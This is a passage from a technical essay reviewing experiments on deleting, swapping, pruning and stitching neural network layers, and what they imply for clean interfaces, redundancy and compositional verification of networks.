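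Garcia interprets the pair differently. When he replaced both layers with the average of their weights, the divergence rose from 0.036 to 1.85. He concludes that the layers compute approximately the same function in different ways, so averaging their weights destroys both. But the deletion figures would fit equally well if the layers computed two different functions, neither of which matters much on ordinary text.

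Tolerance to interchange also falls as the layers get farther apart. Garcia writes that interchange did no more harm than replacement in any pair he tested, but an appendix to his paper contains exceptions. He trained two 152-million-parameter models from scratch, which differed in how they represent word order. For neighbouring layers, the median ratio of interchange damage to replacement damage was 0.35 in one model and 0.56 in the other. For layers three positions apart, it was 1.16 and 1.24. One likely reason is that interchange puts two layers in positions they weren't trained in, while replacement disturbs only one. Results from neighbouring swaps, such as those of Lad and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence about swaps over longer distances.

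The gap between the tests grows during training. In Pythia 1.4B, the replacement score exceeded the interchange score by 0.034 on average before training and by 0.403 at the end. The median gap at the end was 0.067, so a minority of pairs accounts for most of the average. Training seems to make some layers much harder to substitute without making their order matter to the same degree. If training turned all the layers into standard parts, one would expect the opposite.

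### Similarity and importance are different again

Some pruning methods choose which layers to delete without disturbing any of them first. Block Influence, for example, measures the angle between the vectors entering and leaving a layer, on the assumption that a layer that barely turns the vector is dispensable. Deleting the layers it selected in Llama-3.1-8B (2, 3 and 5) raised perplexity by 489.5%, about twelve times the increase from deleting Garcia's random set.

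The small-updates explanation of robustness calls for caution, because a layer's update can be small relative to the residual stream and still supply something that later layers depend on. The vectors before and after an indispensable layer can also be very similar, so similarity alone does not establish a common interface.

*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) examined the channels inside each layer of three kinds of image network. It ranked channels by how strongly they captured variation in their input and by how closely they tracked the network's margin for the right answer. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.7 before training, in the two networks reported, but were almost uncorrelated in the trained networks (0.01). Measures of local signal and overlap with other channels were more reliable than measures of task relevance at predicting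 which channels could be removed safely. A channel can be highly informative and still dispensable because its neighbours carry overlapping information. The study removed channels, not whole layers, but it illustrates why a single importance score cannot identify redundancy.

### Losses from several deletions

Tolerance to one deletion does not guarantee tolerance to several. Garcia deleted layers 5, 13 and 15 from GPT-2 Medium, separately and together:

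| Layers deleted | Rise in perplexity | Sum of the separate rises |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1% | |
| 15 | 5.4% | |
| 13 | 6.5% | |
| 5 and 15 | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 5, 13 and 15 | 22.3% | 17.0% |

(The paper gives the last sum as 16.5%, but its own figures add up to 17.0%.)

Deleting the layers together raises perplexity by more than the sum of the separate rises, as one would expect if the layers backed each other up. But part of the excess arises because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so when losses add, perplexities multiply. Three independent rises of 5.1, 5.4 and 6.5% would combine to about 18.0%, which leaves an excess of roughly 4 percentage points. Measured in loss, deleting all three layers together did about 1.2 times as much damage as the three separate deletions combined. For the name-moving heads and their backups in GPT-2 Small, the ratio was 1.9.

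Compounding errors can explain an excess of this size without any backup between layers. Suppose the damage equals the square of the error in some number the network computes. A deletion that shifts the number by 1 does damage of 1. Two such deletions shift it by 2 and do damage of 4, which is twice the sum of the separate damages, even though neither layer compensates for the other. If the two errors had opposite signs, they would cancel and the joint damage would be 0. A mild excess shows only that the errors tend to reinforce each other, so it is weak evidence of mutual backup.

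Some of Garcia's other results are harder to explain this way. One pruning method, which measured the effect of deleting each layer separately, ranked layers 2 and 3 of GPT-2 Medium as the least important. Deleting layer 3 alone raised perplexity by 5.3%, but deleting both raised it by 63.2%. Deleting layer 2 seems to do little harm when layer 3 is present. On a shorter test text, deleting layer 16 raised perplexity by 4.8%, and deleting layers 2 and 16 together raised it by 6.5%.

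This looks much more like the max(a, b) example, where either part is enough but losing both is serious. It could also be a threshold effect, in which later layers still work with one early step missing but not two. Telling these apart would require measuring whether layer 3 contributes more when layer 2 is absent, which the paper does not report.

Deleting another layer can also reduce the damage from previous deletions. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layer 1 raised perplexity by 23.0%, and deleting layers 1 and 2 raised it by 422.8%. Deleting layers 1, 2 and 3 raised it by only 111.8%, so keeping layer 3 made perplexity worse when the two layers before it were missing.

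That result suggests layer 3 relies on some property of its input that layers 1 and 2 normally provide, which in contract terms would be an assumption that the deletion violated. This inference rests on three perplexity scores, which aren't enough to identify the property or to tell whether anyone could state it compactly.

Pruning methods that account for these interactions can do better than those that rank layers one at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, a method that remeasured the remaining layers after each deletion removed layers 10, 11 and 25, degrading performance by 28.3% instead of about 40%. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) also models dependencies between layers and attributes its better results on difficult reasoning tests to this. Layers that are each safe to delete alone are therefore not necessarily safe to delete together, whichever explanation of robustness is right.

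### Averages and the worst prompt

For GPT-2 Medium's best replacement pair, KL divergence averaged 0.036 but reached 0.25 on the worst prompt. The gap was larger for layers 4 and 6, which had a similar mean of 0.042 but a maximum of 1.00.

If the original model is certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.036 means that the altered model still gives that token a probability of about 96%. The probability falls to 78% at a divergence of 0.25 and to 37% at 1.00.

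Garcia attributes the high values to prompts with unusual token distributions. He also found that ranking all 276 pairs by mean and by maximum gave similar orders, with a correlation above 0.92, so the mean is a reasonable guide to which pairs are relatively safe, but not to how bad the worst case is. Testing more prompts could raise the maximum but not lower it.

The choice of text affects the ranking too. With 100 varied prompts, including code, dialogue and poetry, layers 4 and 5 were the best neighbouring pair. With 500 prompts from Wikipedia, layers 1 and 2 were. Garcia suggests that uniform prose makes fewer demands on the early layers. (One set of averages in the paper cannot be right as described. It gives layers 4 and 5 a mean of 0.001 over both directions of replacement, although one direction alone has a mean of 0.036.)

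Neither reading can rest on a mean score, since rare inputs can break a contract or defeat a backup.

### Arithmetic and code

Deleting layer 17 from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by only 2.5%, and accuracy on three multiple-choice tests fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points. But accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the exact last word of a passage, fell from 66.2% to 49.6%, a loss of about a quarter of its correct answers.

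Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences systematically in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They deleted one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Mistral), then tested the shortened models on mathematical word problems (GSM8K), programming tasks (HumanEval+) and summarisation (XSUM).

Deleting some layers, such as early layers in Qwen and some of the deeper layers in Llama, made little difference to any of the scores. Deleting certain others caused sharp drops in mathematics and programming, and the depth of these layers varied between models. Summaries remained largely stable unless the deletion damaged the model's writing in general.

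Shrestha and colleagues measured repetition, which is common in pruned models, and found that it could not explain all the failures. Near the sharpest drops in Qwen's and Llama's scores, the text was still largely fluent. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made the model keep generating text after it had already given a valid answer, but its scores did not fall.

To isolate arithmetic, they asked questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and checked only the first token of the answer, so the model did not have to write out any reasoning. Across 200 such questions, deleting layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both its accuracy and the probability it gave to the right digit.

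The same kind of mistake appeared in longer answers. One problem asked how many eggs a farmer collects in a week from 32 chickens that each lay 6 eggs a day. A pruned model set up the calculation correctly but gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. It then also multiplied by 7 incorrectly, giving a final answer of 2,448 eggs instead of 1,344.

Deleting layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the number of mismatched brackets in the code it generated. A typical error is `arr[n - 1 - i)`, which opens with a square bracket and closes with a round one. This makes the whole program invalid but would barely change a score averaged over all the tokens.

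These results limit how far redundancy can explain layer robustness. If other layers could supply the same effect, deleting one would not sharply reduce arithmetic performance. At least for these tasks, the models depend on particular layers for something that the rest do not immediately replace. The deleted layer may not perform the arithmetic itself, because deleting it also changes the input to every later layer, and the calculation may fail in one of those.

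These experiments do not establish clean interfaces either. They show which task fails when a layer is changed, but specifying an interface requires stating a condition that the vectors at the layer boundary must meet. A layer with a specific job may still be easier to specify than one that contributes a little to everything.

### Choosing an answer and producing it

Qwen3-8B's multiple-choice scores held up much better than its LAMBADA score, possibly because choosing an answer is easier than producing one. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *The Benchmark Illusion* by pruning half of the model's individual weights. They left every layer in place, so their results are only an analogy for layer deletion.

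Wen and colleagues used 200 questions about short passages in each of nine languages. The model answered each question in two ways, by writing an answer and by assigning probabilities to four possible answers, with the most probable one counted as its choice. They then checked how the pruned model handled the questions that the intact model had answered correctly both ways.

In 28% of these cases, the pruned model still chose the right answer but no longer produced it. The rate was 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Two other models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, had rates of 39% and 50% across the same languages.

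In these cases the right answer usually still ranked near the top, with its first token at a median rank of 3.5 among the roughly 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary. On a subset of 100 questions per language, pruning reduced the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always took its most probable next token. But when the model made ten attempts with some randomness, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Showing the model one worked example also reduced the gap between the intact and pruned models in Swahili, from 23.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

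Some of the measured loss may come from strict marking. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model correctly answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The study counts the second answer as a failure, although it is consistent with the first and only less precise.

The pattern did not hold for small models. Qwen models with fewer than 8 billion parameters lost about as much ability to choose the right answer as to produce it, or more. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that larger models store the relevant information more redundantly, but they did not test this mechanism.

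If this is right, the redundancy preserves the answer without preserving the output the user sees. Many small contributions could have this effect, because losing some of them would reduce the right token's lead without removing the signal. The same result means that a contract has to specify the required property precisely, because a vector may be acceptable if the right answer only has to beat three listed alternatives but unacceptable if it has to beat every other token in the vocabulary.

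### What further training restores

Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can repair some of the damage. Garcia used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, for 200 steps on Wikipedia text. Deleting three layers raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B from 23.5 to 26.8, and fine-tuning then lowered it to 19.0. This test used different text samples from the earlier ones.

Part of that improvement came from the model getting better at predicting Wikipedia text, since the same fine-tuning also reduced the intact model's perplexity, to 17.3. The gap between the pruned and intact models fell from 3.3 to 1.7, so the fine-tuning repaired about half the damage. With only one layer deleted, it repaired about 60%.

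Shrestha and colleagues deleted about a quarter of each model's layers and fine-tuned the rest on answers written by the intact version. The pruned Llama model that did best on tests of generated answers kept only 63% of its original performance on those tests, compared with 90% on classification tests. Summarisation, which had mostly tolerated single deletions, also broke down in some cases. No fine-tuned version of Mistral kept more than 11% of its original summarisation score. With only two layers removed, the Qwen and Llama models kept about 85 to 90% of their performance.

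They also trained all the weights of the pruned models specifically on GSM8K problems. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% intact, and Mistral's reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1% intact.

These results are not upper limits, although Shrestha and colleagues describe the setting as favourable. Their Llama model reached 60.1% on GSM8K with the same number of layers missing after fine-tuning on a more general set of questions. Mistral reached 28.5% with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, although it had lost seven layers in that experiment instead of eight. A pruned model's recovery depends on the training as well as on the remaining layers, and Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

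They also tested a publicly released Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then trained further on about 94 billion tokens. Even after additional fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the intact model's score, and still did poorly on single-digit arithmetic. Its developers used a different pruning method and different data, and they reported stronger results after more stages of training, so this evidence is only suggestive.

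Recovery through training shows that the remaining layers can learn to do some of the missing work. Redundancy means that they could already do it before training, so this recovery is not evidence that the original network was redundant. A contract that depends on the old weights would also need a new proof after training.

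## What successful stitching between networks shows

Stitching is the closest of these experiments to replacing a software module, because the new part comes from a network that somebody trained separately. If network f supplies the early layers and network g the late ones, the stitched network is

h(x) = g_late( T( f_early(x) ) )

where T is the trained map.

### The case for a common interface

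The method goes back to *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014). Lenc and Vedaldi asked whether two networks capture the same visual information in different arrangements. They called two representations equivalent if some map turns one into the other, at least approximately, for every image. Such a map always exists if the first representation can be inverted, because the map can undo the first network and then apply the second. They therefore asked whether the map could be simple.

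Their receiving network was AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 categories. They replaced its early layers with those of three other networks, trained on ImageNet, on photographs of places, or on a mixture of both. T was a bank of linear filters. The intact AlexNet had an error rate of 43%, and the stitched networks had these:

| Last layer taken from the other network | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the mixture | Trained on places |
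|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a trained map, the error was above 99%. With one, even the worst combination did far better than chance.

Bansal and colleagues extended the method and described two extreme possibilities: every training run could produce its own incompatible internal representations (the "snowflakes" scenario), or all successful networks could learn roughly the same ones (the "Anna Karenina" scenario). The team trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks from different random starting weights, using six designs that included a 164-layer residual network and a transformer. Stitching the networks together lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, joining early layers trained without labels to late layers trained with them lowered accuracy by at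 most about 5 points.

Replacing the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with early layers trained on 25,000 raised its accuracy, and early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one. Bansal and colleagues conclude that networks have "a certain kind of modularity", because better layers can be plugged in without retraining everything.

Successful stitching is the best experimental evidence for a common interface. Nothing in training requires two separate networks to be compatible, yet a linear map is enough to connect them, and upgrading one part benefits the other. The map adds no new kind of processing, since in the convolutional networks it can be merged into a neighbouring layer. One would expect these results if training led networks towards a standard format at each boundary.

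### Distant layers also fit together

If networks use a standard format at each depth, a layer should fit best at the matching depth of another network. Hernandez and colleagues expected this pattern when they trained 16 small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. For each pair, they joined every block of one network to every block of the other.

A block's output worked well when stitched into another network at the matching depth or any earlier depth. The receiving network could take vectors that the first network had almost finished processing, run them through most of its own layers, and still classify the images accurately. Stitching from an early block to a much later one worked badly, which is less surprising because a simple map can't replace the skipped layers.

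Hernandez and colleagues consider two explanations. Networks may preserve more information than people usually assume, or at least the information about the class, which is all that stitching requires here. Alternatively, the map may be "hacking" the receiver by producing unrealistic vectors that happen to lead to the right answer. To check for hacking, they trained a second map to imitate the receiver's normal activations. They expected a hacking map's output to be many orders of magnitude further from those activations than the second map's output. The original map's output was usually further away, but by much less than that, so the test was inconclusive.

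### Colour, shape and random noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that they knew relied on different information. They used images of handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own background colour, so either colour or shape was enough to identify it. One network had learned to use only shape, because its training images had random backgrounds, and another had learned to use only colour. When they stitched the early layers of the colour network to the late layers of the shape network, the combined network was more accurate than the intact shape network at every boundary they tried.

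To rule out the possibility that information about shape had leaked through the colour network, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the map on plain patches of colour with no digits. The receiving network had been trained only on grey digits, which it classified with 99.0% accuracy, yet the stitched network sorted the colours with 100% accuracy.

They then replaced the sending network with ten random vectors, one per class, and generated 6,000 noisy copies of each. These copies also stitched perfectly into the shape network. In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that the right answer for an image of a 7 was 8. This also worked, especially at the later boundaries.

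Smith and colleagues think these results are possible because the vectors form well-separated clusters. Linear algebra supports them. Suppose that c_1, …, c_k are the centres of the sender's clusters, and that the receiver's late layers classify the vectors t_1, …, t_k correctly. If the centres are linearly independent, which requires at least k dimensions, there is a matrix M such that

M c_i = t_i for every i

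Networks of this kind often have hundreds of channels near the end, and there are only ten digits. The map can then act as a lookup table with ten entries, matching each class in one network to the corresponding class in the other, or to a different class if the labels require it. When Smith and colleagues added more noise around each centre, so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

The same mechanism could explain some of the improvements that Bansal and colleagues found. A network trained on more images probably separates the classes better, which would make it easier for the stitching layer to match each class in one network to the same class in the other.

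Clusters explain less when the task is harder or the boundary is earlier. In an ImageNet network, clustered noise reached 97% accuracy before the third block and 100% at later boundaries, compared with 76% for the intact network on real photographs. Accuracy stayed below 5% before the first and second blocks, though Smith and colleagues note that training the map for longer might have improved this. They also failed to stitch a network trained on images with altered textures into an ordinary ImageNet network, so stitching does not work for every pair of networks.

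### Stricter maps and stronger baselines

The standard reply is the random-network check described earlier, which *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also suggests for measuring how much unwanted learning the map does. But this check can't detect a map that only matches classes between networks, because a random network doesn't cluster its vectors neatly by class. Noise clustered by class would be a harder baseline to beat. If such noise stitches as well as a trained network does, the trained network's success shows only that it separates the classes.

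A random sender is also a less useful baseline near the input. Hernandez and colleagues found that it could do well if both cuts came early, because a few random layers change the image little enough for the map to undo. Stitching is therefore most informative in the middle of a network, where a random sender has scrambled the image too much for the map to recover and the classes are not yet cleanly separated. In AlexNet's third layer, the error rose by 3 percentage points with a sender trained on ImageNet and by 7 with one trained on places. This suggests that the networks share much, but not everything.

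Another reply is to restrict the map. An orthogonal map can only rotate and reflect, so it preserves every length and angle, whereas a general linear or affine map (a linear map plus a constant) can also stretch some directions and shrink others. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) compared these families by how well a map could reconstruct one layer's activations from another's. Similarity was higher with affine maps than with orthogonal ones in all their comparisons. Two layers can look quite different under one family and nearly identical under the other, so a stitching result is incomplete without the family of maps used.

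An orthogonal map can't turn every set of clusters into every other set. But if ten cluster centres have the same length and are all equally far from one another, some orthogonal map will move each centre to the position of the next, so the shifted-label trick still works. Restricting the map makes success more impressive, but it doesn't guarantee that a vector keeps its meaning.

### Matching activations instead of scores

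Most of these experiments use task loss matching, which trains T to make the final answers correct. Direct matching instead trains it to reproduce the vectors that the receiver's own early layers would have supplied, by minimising the average over the training images of

‖ T( f_early(x) ) − g_early(x) ‖

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two methods on ten residual networks and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They first checked whether a layer stitches best to itself within one network. They then checked whether it stitches best to the layer at the same depth in another network of the same design. The table gives the share of layers that passed:

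| | Task loss matching | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer, residual networks | 64% | 100% |
| Same layer, transformers | 24% | 100% |
| Corresponding layer, residual networks | 35% | 66% |
| Corresponding layer, transformers | 10% | 12% |

Random choice would succeed about 12.5% of the time in the residual networks, which have 8 blocks, and about 8% of the time in the transformers, which have 12. Neither method was much better than chance at finding the corresponding layer in the transformers. Task loss matching also failed within a single network, which is more striking because the corresponding layer is then the same layer, with the same format.

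Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the map was producing vectors unlike any the receiver normally gets. They trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from unusual ones. For most pairs of layers, the detector could separate the task-trained map's output from normal activations almost perfectly, even though the stitched network was usually still accurate. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the map started as the identity and only had to stay that way. When direct matching gave good accuracy, its vectors looked normal. This is much stronger evidence for the hacking hypothesis than Hernandez and colleagues had.

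Task loss matching selects for vectors in W, the set that the late layers handle acceptably. Nothing in the method keeps those vectors inside R, the set that the receiver's own early layers can produce. The detector is based on typical activations, so a vector it flags might still be in R, produced by some rare image. Successful stitching, like a harmless deletion or swap, is therefore evidence that W extends beyond R, which leaves room for a short contract, but it doesn't show what shape W has there.

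Direct matching can also be too strict. If half the entries in the receiver's vector are noise that later layers ignore, no map will reproduce them, and the distance stays large even if the networks are compatible in everything that affects the output. Lenc and Vedaldi found a related problem when they trained maps to undo the effect of flipping an image upside down. From the third layer of AlexNet onwards, classification was less accurate with the maps that reproduced the activations most closely than with maps trained on the task.

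### Inputs that one network cannot tell apart

Even a perfect match on the test images can hide a difference on other inputs. Suppose f_early(x) = |x| and g_early(x) = x. If every test input is positive, the two functions agree exactly and T can be the identity. But for x = −3, f_early gives 3 while g_early gives −3. No map T can recover the sign, because f_early discards it.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, designed a test for such cases. For each training image x, they adjust random noise until f_early gives almost the same vector for the result, x′, as for x. They then train T to make the stitched network respond to x′ as the intact g does, and test it on ordinary images. T learns a useful translation if g also treats x and x′ alike, and a wrong one otherwise. In the example, with x = 3 and x′ = −3, T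 would learn to turn 3 into −3 and would fail on the original input.

They applied this to a network trained on CIFAR-10 images with an added coloured pixel that revealed the class. Under ordinary stitching, its deeper layers appeared highly compatible with a normal CIFAR-10 network, even with direct matching. With the new training images, agreement between the stitched network and the receiver quickly fell to chance. In another experiment, they added pixel patterns that neither network had been trained on. Ordinary maps learned to use the patterns, whether trained to match outputs or activations. The new method greatly reduced this.

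Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested robust networks, which are trained on adversarial examples (images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes). With ordinary stitching, robust and non-robust networks appeared compatible on clean images. The new method revealed differences between them and showed the most agreement between pairs of robust networks. When T was trained on adversarial examples to match the receiver's final output, it failed on such examples if the late layers came from a non-robust network.

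These tests come closer to what a contract requires because they search for inputs on which the two networks disagree, but they can't prove that no such inputs remain. A failed test also doesn't necessarily mean that a contract is broken, since x′ may look nothing like a photograph and a contract could exclude such images from its assumption. All of the experiments used image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to compare their results with.

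### Stitching in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega argue that a single map can establish only half of what people want from stitching. Let Z_1 and Z_2 be the activations of two networks at their boundaries, and Y the right answer. Suppose there is no limit on the map and the late layers make the best possible use of Z_2. Then Z_1 can replace Z_2 without loss exactly when

I(Z_2 ; Y | Z_1) = 0

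The left side is the conditional mutual information, the amount of information Z_2 adds about the answer once Z_1 is known. The two representations count as functionally similar only if I(Z_1 ; Y | Z_2) is also zero.

Suppose the task is to name a digit, and all ten are equally common. Z_1 identifies the digit, but Z_2 reveals only whether it is odd or even. Late layers trained on Z_2 can be right at most 20% of the time, and a map from Z_1 into those layers can easily match that. When Z_2 is mapped into the late layers trained on Z_1, accuracy falls from 100% to 20%. Someone who tested only the first direction would find no stitching penalty.

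Real stitching maps are limited, so Almudévar and Ortega consider only usable information, the part that a chosen family of maps and predictors can exploit. The increase in loss after stitching then measures how much usable information the replacement layer lacks. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks, none of them transformers, and scored each pair by the worse of its two stitching directions. Many pairs did about equally well in both directions, but others did much better in one direction than the other.

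Testing both directions would catch the one-way results that Hernandez and colleagues found. It would not distinguish colour from shape in the digit images, because either one determines the answer and so both equations hold. Smith and colleagues stitched that pair in the opposite direction, and at some layers the stitched network was again more accurate than the receiver alone.

Similarity also depends on how detailed the task is. Two networks that are equivalent for a detailed task are equivalent for any coarser version of it, but the reverse isn't always true. Almudévar and Ortega checked this by grouping 100 image classes into 20 broader ones, and the similarity scores were almost always at least as high for the broader classes. A small stitching penalty on one task therefore doesn't show that the early layers provide what a more detailed task would need.

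### From one working map to every conforming component

A successful stitching experiment supports this claim:

for one particular f, there is a map T such that g_late( T( f_early(x) ) ) is accurate on average over the test data

A contract with assumption A, boundary condition I and guarantee G requires much more of the late layers:

for every component M with ⟨A⟩ M ⟨I⟩, and every x that satisfies A, g_late( M(x) ) satisfies G

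The experiment does not specify I. In a stitched network, f_early and T together replace the old component, and training has adjusted T until the combination works with this particular g_late. The resulting map connects these two networks but doesn't show how to build a third that would fit them. Joining each of ten networks to every other in both directions would take 90 such maps, whereas ten parts built to a common standard would need none. Retraining f or g may also require a new map, so a stitching result doesn't pass the test of independence.

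Stitching results also cover only the kinds of input that were tested. If a stitched network made no mistakes on 10,000 test images, we could be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar images was below 0.03%, but we would know nothing about its error rate on other kinds of image. In practice, stitched networks make many mistakes. If stitching lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, the stitched network makes 300 more errors on a test set of that size than the intact network does. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* bounds the error after stitching by a measure of similarity between the networks, but the bound applies to the average error, not the worst case.

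Failed stitching is also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity regard it as good evidence that two layers are not functionally similar, because task loss matching is so permissive. Smith and colleagues caution that training may not have found a map that works. On either view, failure is not evidence against a contract, because the early layers of f may not satisfy I.

### Whether redundancy could explain success

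Redundancy in the receiver can make stitching easier, because the map doesn't have to reproduce every signal the late layers normally receive. Suppose the late layers compute max(a, b), where a comes from an object's shape and b from its colour. A sender that recognises only colour can supply b and leave a at zero, and the stitched network will work whenever colour is enough.

But stitching can succeed without redundancy or a clean interface. Two networks with no redundancy might each represent many classes by an arbitrary code, as in the earlier example of a boundary with no compact contract. A linear map could still translate one code into the other perfectly if the vectors in the first code were linearly independent. The digit network that Smith and colleagues trained on shape is a partial example, because it had learned to ignore colour and so had no spare colour signal for the map to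 use.

Successful stitching is weak evidence for either clean interfaces or diffuse redundancy. It is better evidence about how networks format information, especially in the middle layers, where networks with different training still seem to arrange much of the same information in ways that a simple map can convert. A researcher could use such a map to translate the directions in a proposed contract from one network to another, but would then have to prove the contract again for the second network.

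### Testing a stated contract

A stitching experiment could test a contract if the researchers wrote the contract first. For a digit classifier, they might choose ten directions u_0, …, u_9 at the boundary and require that, for every permitted image of digit c, the activation vector y satisfies

y · u_c ≥ y · u_k + 1 for every k ≠ c

They would then try to prove that the late layers output c for every vector that meets this condition. Separately, other people would train new early parts to meet it, without running the late layers or using their gradients. They would then join the early parts to the late layers with no trained map between them. If an early part needed a map to meet the condition, the map would have to count as part of it and be finished before the join.

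This would deal with the colour and shape problem explicitly. A part that used colour could conform if the contract assumed only images in which each digit had its own colour. If the contract allowed any background, that part would violate the condition and the researchers would reject it before joining anything. A map that turned 7s into 8s would also fail, because the condition ties each vector to the digit in the image.

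The new parts should differ from each other as much as possible, and some should barely meet the condition. Researchers should also search for difficult inputs rather than rely on a random sample. As a control, they could include parts that violate the condition. If those worked equally well, the condition would probably be stricter than the late layers need.

Direct matching suggests a ready-made contract, which is that a new part M must stay within some distance ε of the old one:

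‖ M(x) − g_early(x) ‖ ≤ ε for every permitted x

Suppose a contract requires a replacement part's output to stay within a distance ε of the old part's output. If the late layers never magnify a difference by more than a factor K, the final output can change by at most Kε, which is 0.5 when K = 50 and ε = 0.01. But this contract defines a good replacement by reference to the old part's weights, so it is neither compact nor independent of the old part. Direct matching does not guarantee that the contract is met, because it minimises the average distance rather than the largest.

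None of these stitching studies stated a boundary condition before training the map. If one did, a single part that met the condition but produced a wrong answer would refute the claim about the late layers. Successful parts could not prove the claim, however many there were, because it also covers vectors that none of them produces.

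## What each reading predicts for compositional verification

Clean interfaces and diffuse redundancy lead to different expectations about how hard it would be to prove something about a network part by part. These expectations are inferred from the definitions of the two properties, and the experiments on deletion, swapping and stitching were not designed to test them.

### Proofs under clean interfaces

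If a boundary has a contract I that passes the four tests, a verifier can prove once that the late layers behave acceptably for every vector that satisfies I. An engineer who retrains or replaces the early layers then only has to prove that the new ones produce vectors that satisfy I. If the late layers change, the proof about the early ones remains valid.

The computation needed for verification should also grow slowly with depth. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, write that compositional methods could replace reasoning about the product of the parts with reasoning about their sum. Suppose each of 32 layers contains one neuron that can be on or off. Checking the whole network may involve 2^32 combinations, about 4.3 billion, while proving each layer separately involves two cases per layer, 64 in all. Real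 verifiers rule out many combinations early, and the figure of 64 leaves out the work of finding the contracts.

Clean interfaces do not by themselves predict that a network will survive the loss of a layer, as the example of the compiler showed. But a single contract shared by many boundaries does. If the same condition I holds at every boundary in the middle of a network, each middle block B satisfies

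⟨I⟩ B ⟨I⟩

If a vector satisfies I before B, then skipping B, running it twice or moving it elsewhere in the middle preserves I. The proof of the final guarantee still works after any of these changes, and even if we delete every middle block.

So even if the middle layers share a format, a contract shared by all their boundaries can only prove properties that the network would keep without those layers. A limit on the size of the output might be such a property, but correct arithmetic is not, because deleting certain middle layers makes language models worse at it. To prove properties that depend on the middle layers, the contracts have to change with depth, and skipping a block may then leave the next block's assumption unmet.

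### Two layers that compensate for each other

Let a be a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. One block writes a into the first coordinate of the residual stream, another writes 1 − a into the second, and the boundary comes after both blocks. A later layer adds the two coordinates, and the sum is acceptable if it is between 0.9 and 1.1.

The true sum is always 1, but separate ranges have to allow every value from 0 to 1 for each coordinate. They therefore also allow the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the verifier can only conclude that the sum lies between 0 and 2. Narrower ranges would exclude vectors that the network really produces. If p and q are the two coordinates, the relational contract

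p + q = 1

is short and proves the property immediately.

A verifier could also split the inputs into cases. If a lies in an interval of width 0.1, then 1 − a also lies in an interval of that width, and adding the two ranges bounds the sum between 0.9 and 1.1. Ten cases are enough for one pair of coordinates. For ten independent pairs, splitting all the ranges at once would produce 10^10 cases, although ten equations describe the same relations.

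Neither block has a useful contract of its own here. The second block writes a number between 0 and 1, but that guarantee is too weak. More precisely, it writes 1 − a, which is a strong enough guarantee but refers to what the other block does.

How serious this is depends on where the second block gets its number. If it reads p and writes 1 − p, an engineer can replace the first block with any other block that writes to that coordinate, and the sum will still be 1. If instead both blocks work from the original input and training has tuned them to each other, a new first block might write 1 where the old one wrote 0. The second block would still write 1, and the sum would be 2. Self-repair is some evidence that later components respond to the outputs of earlier ones, but it is usually incomplete, so a real relation of this kind would probably hold only approximately.

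Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) dealt with the same problem in real but tiny models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Some of the proofs need the minimum of a sum f + g. If f contains a quantity k and g contains −k, the two cancel in the sum, but minimising f and g separately loses this cancellation because k can take a different value in each.

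To solve this, they added the average of one term, which carries most of the shared quantity, to the other term before minimising. In one family of proofs, this raised the accuracy they could prove from 34.9% to 70.2% on average, with about the same amount of computation. The models' true accuracy was 99.9%.

### Guarantees that any k of n layers may fail

If a network is robust because it has spare parts, the natural guarantee is a joint one:

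for every set S of at most k layers, and every x that satisfies A, the network without S gives an acceptable output

The number of sets grows quickly. For a network with 32 layers, it is:

| Layers removed | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 496 |
| 3 | 4,960 |
| 4 | 35,960 |

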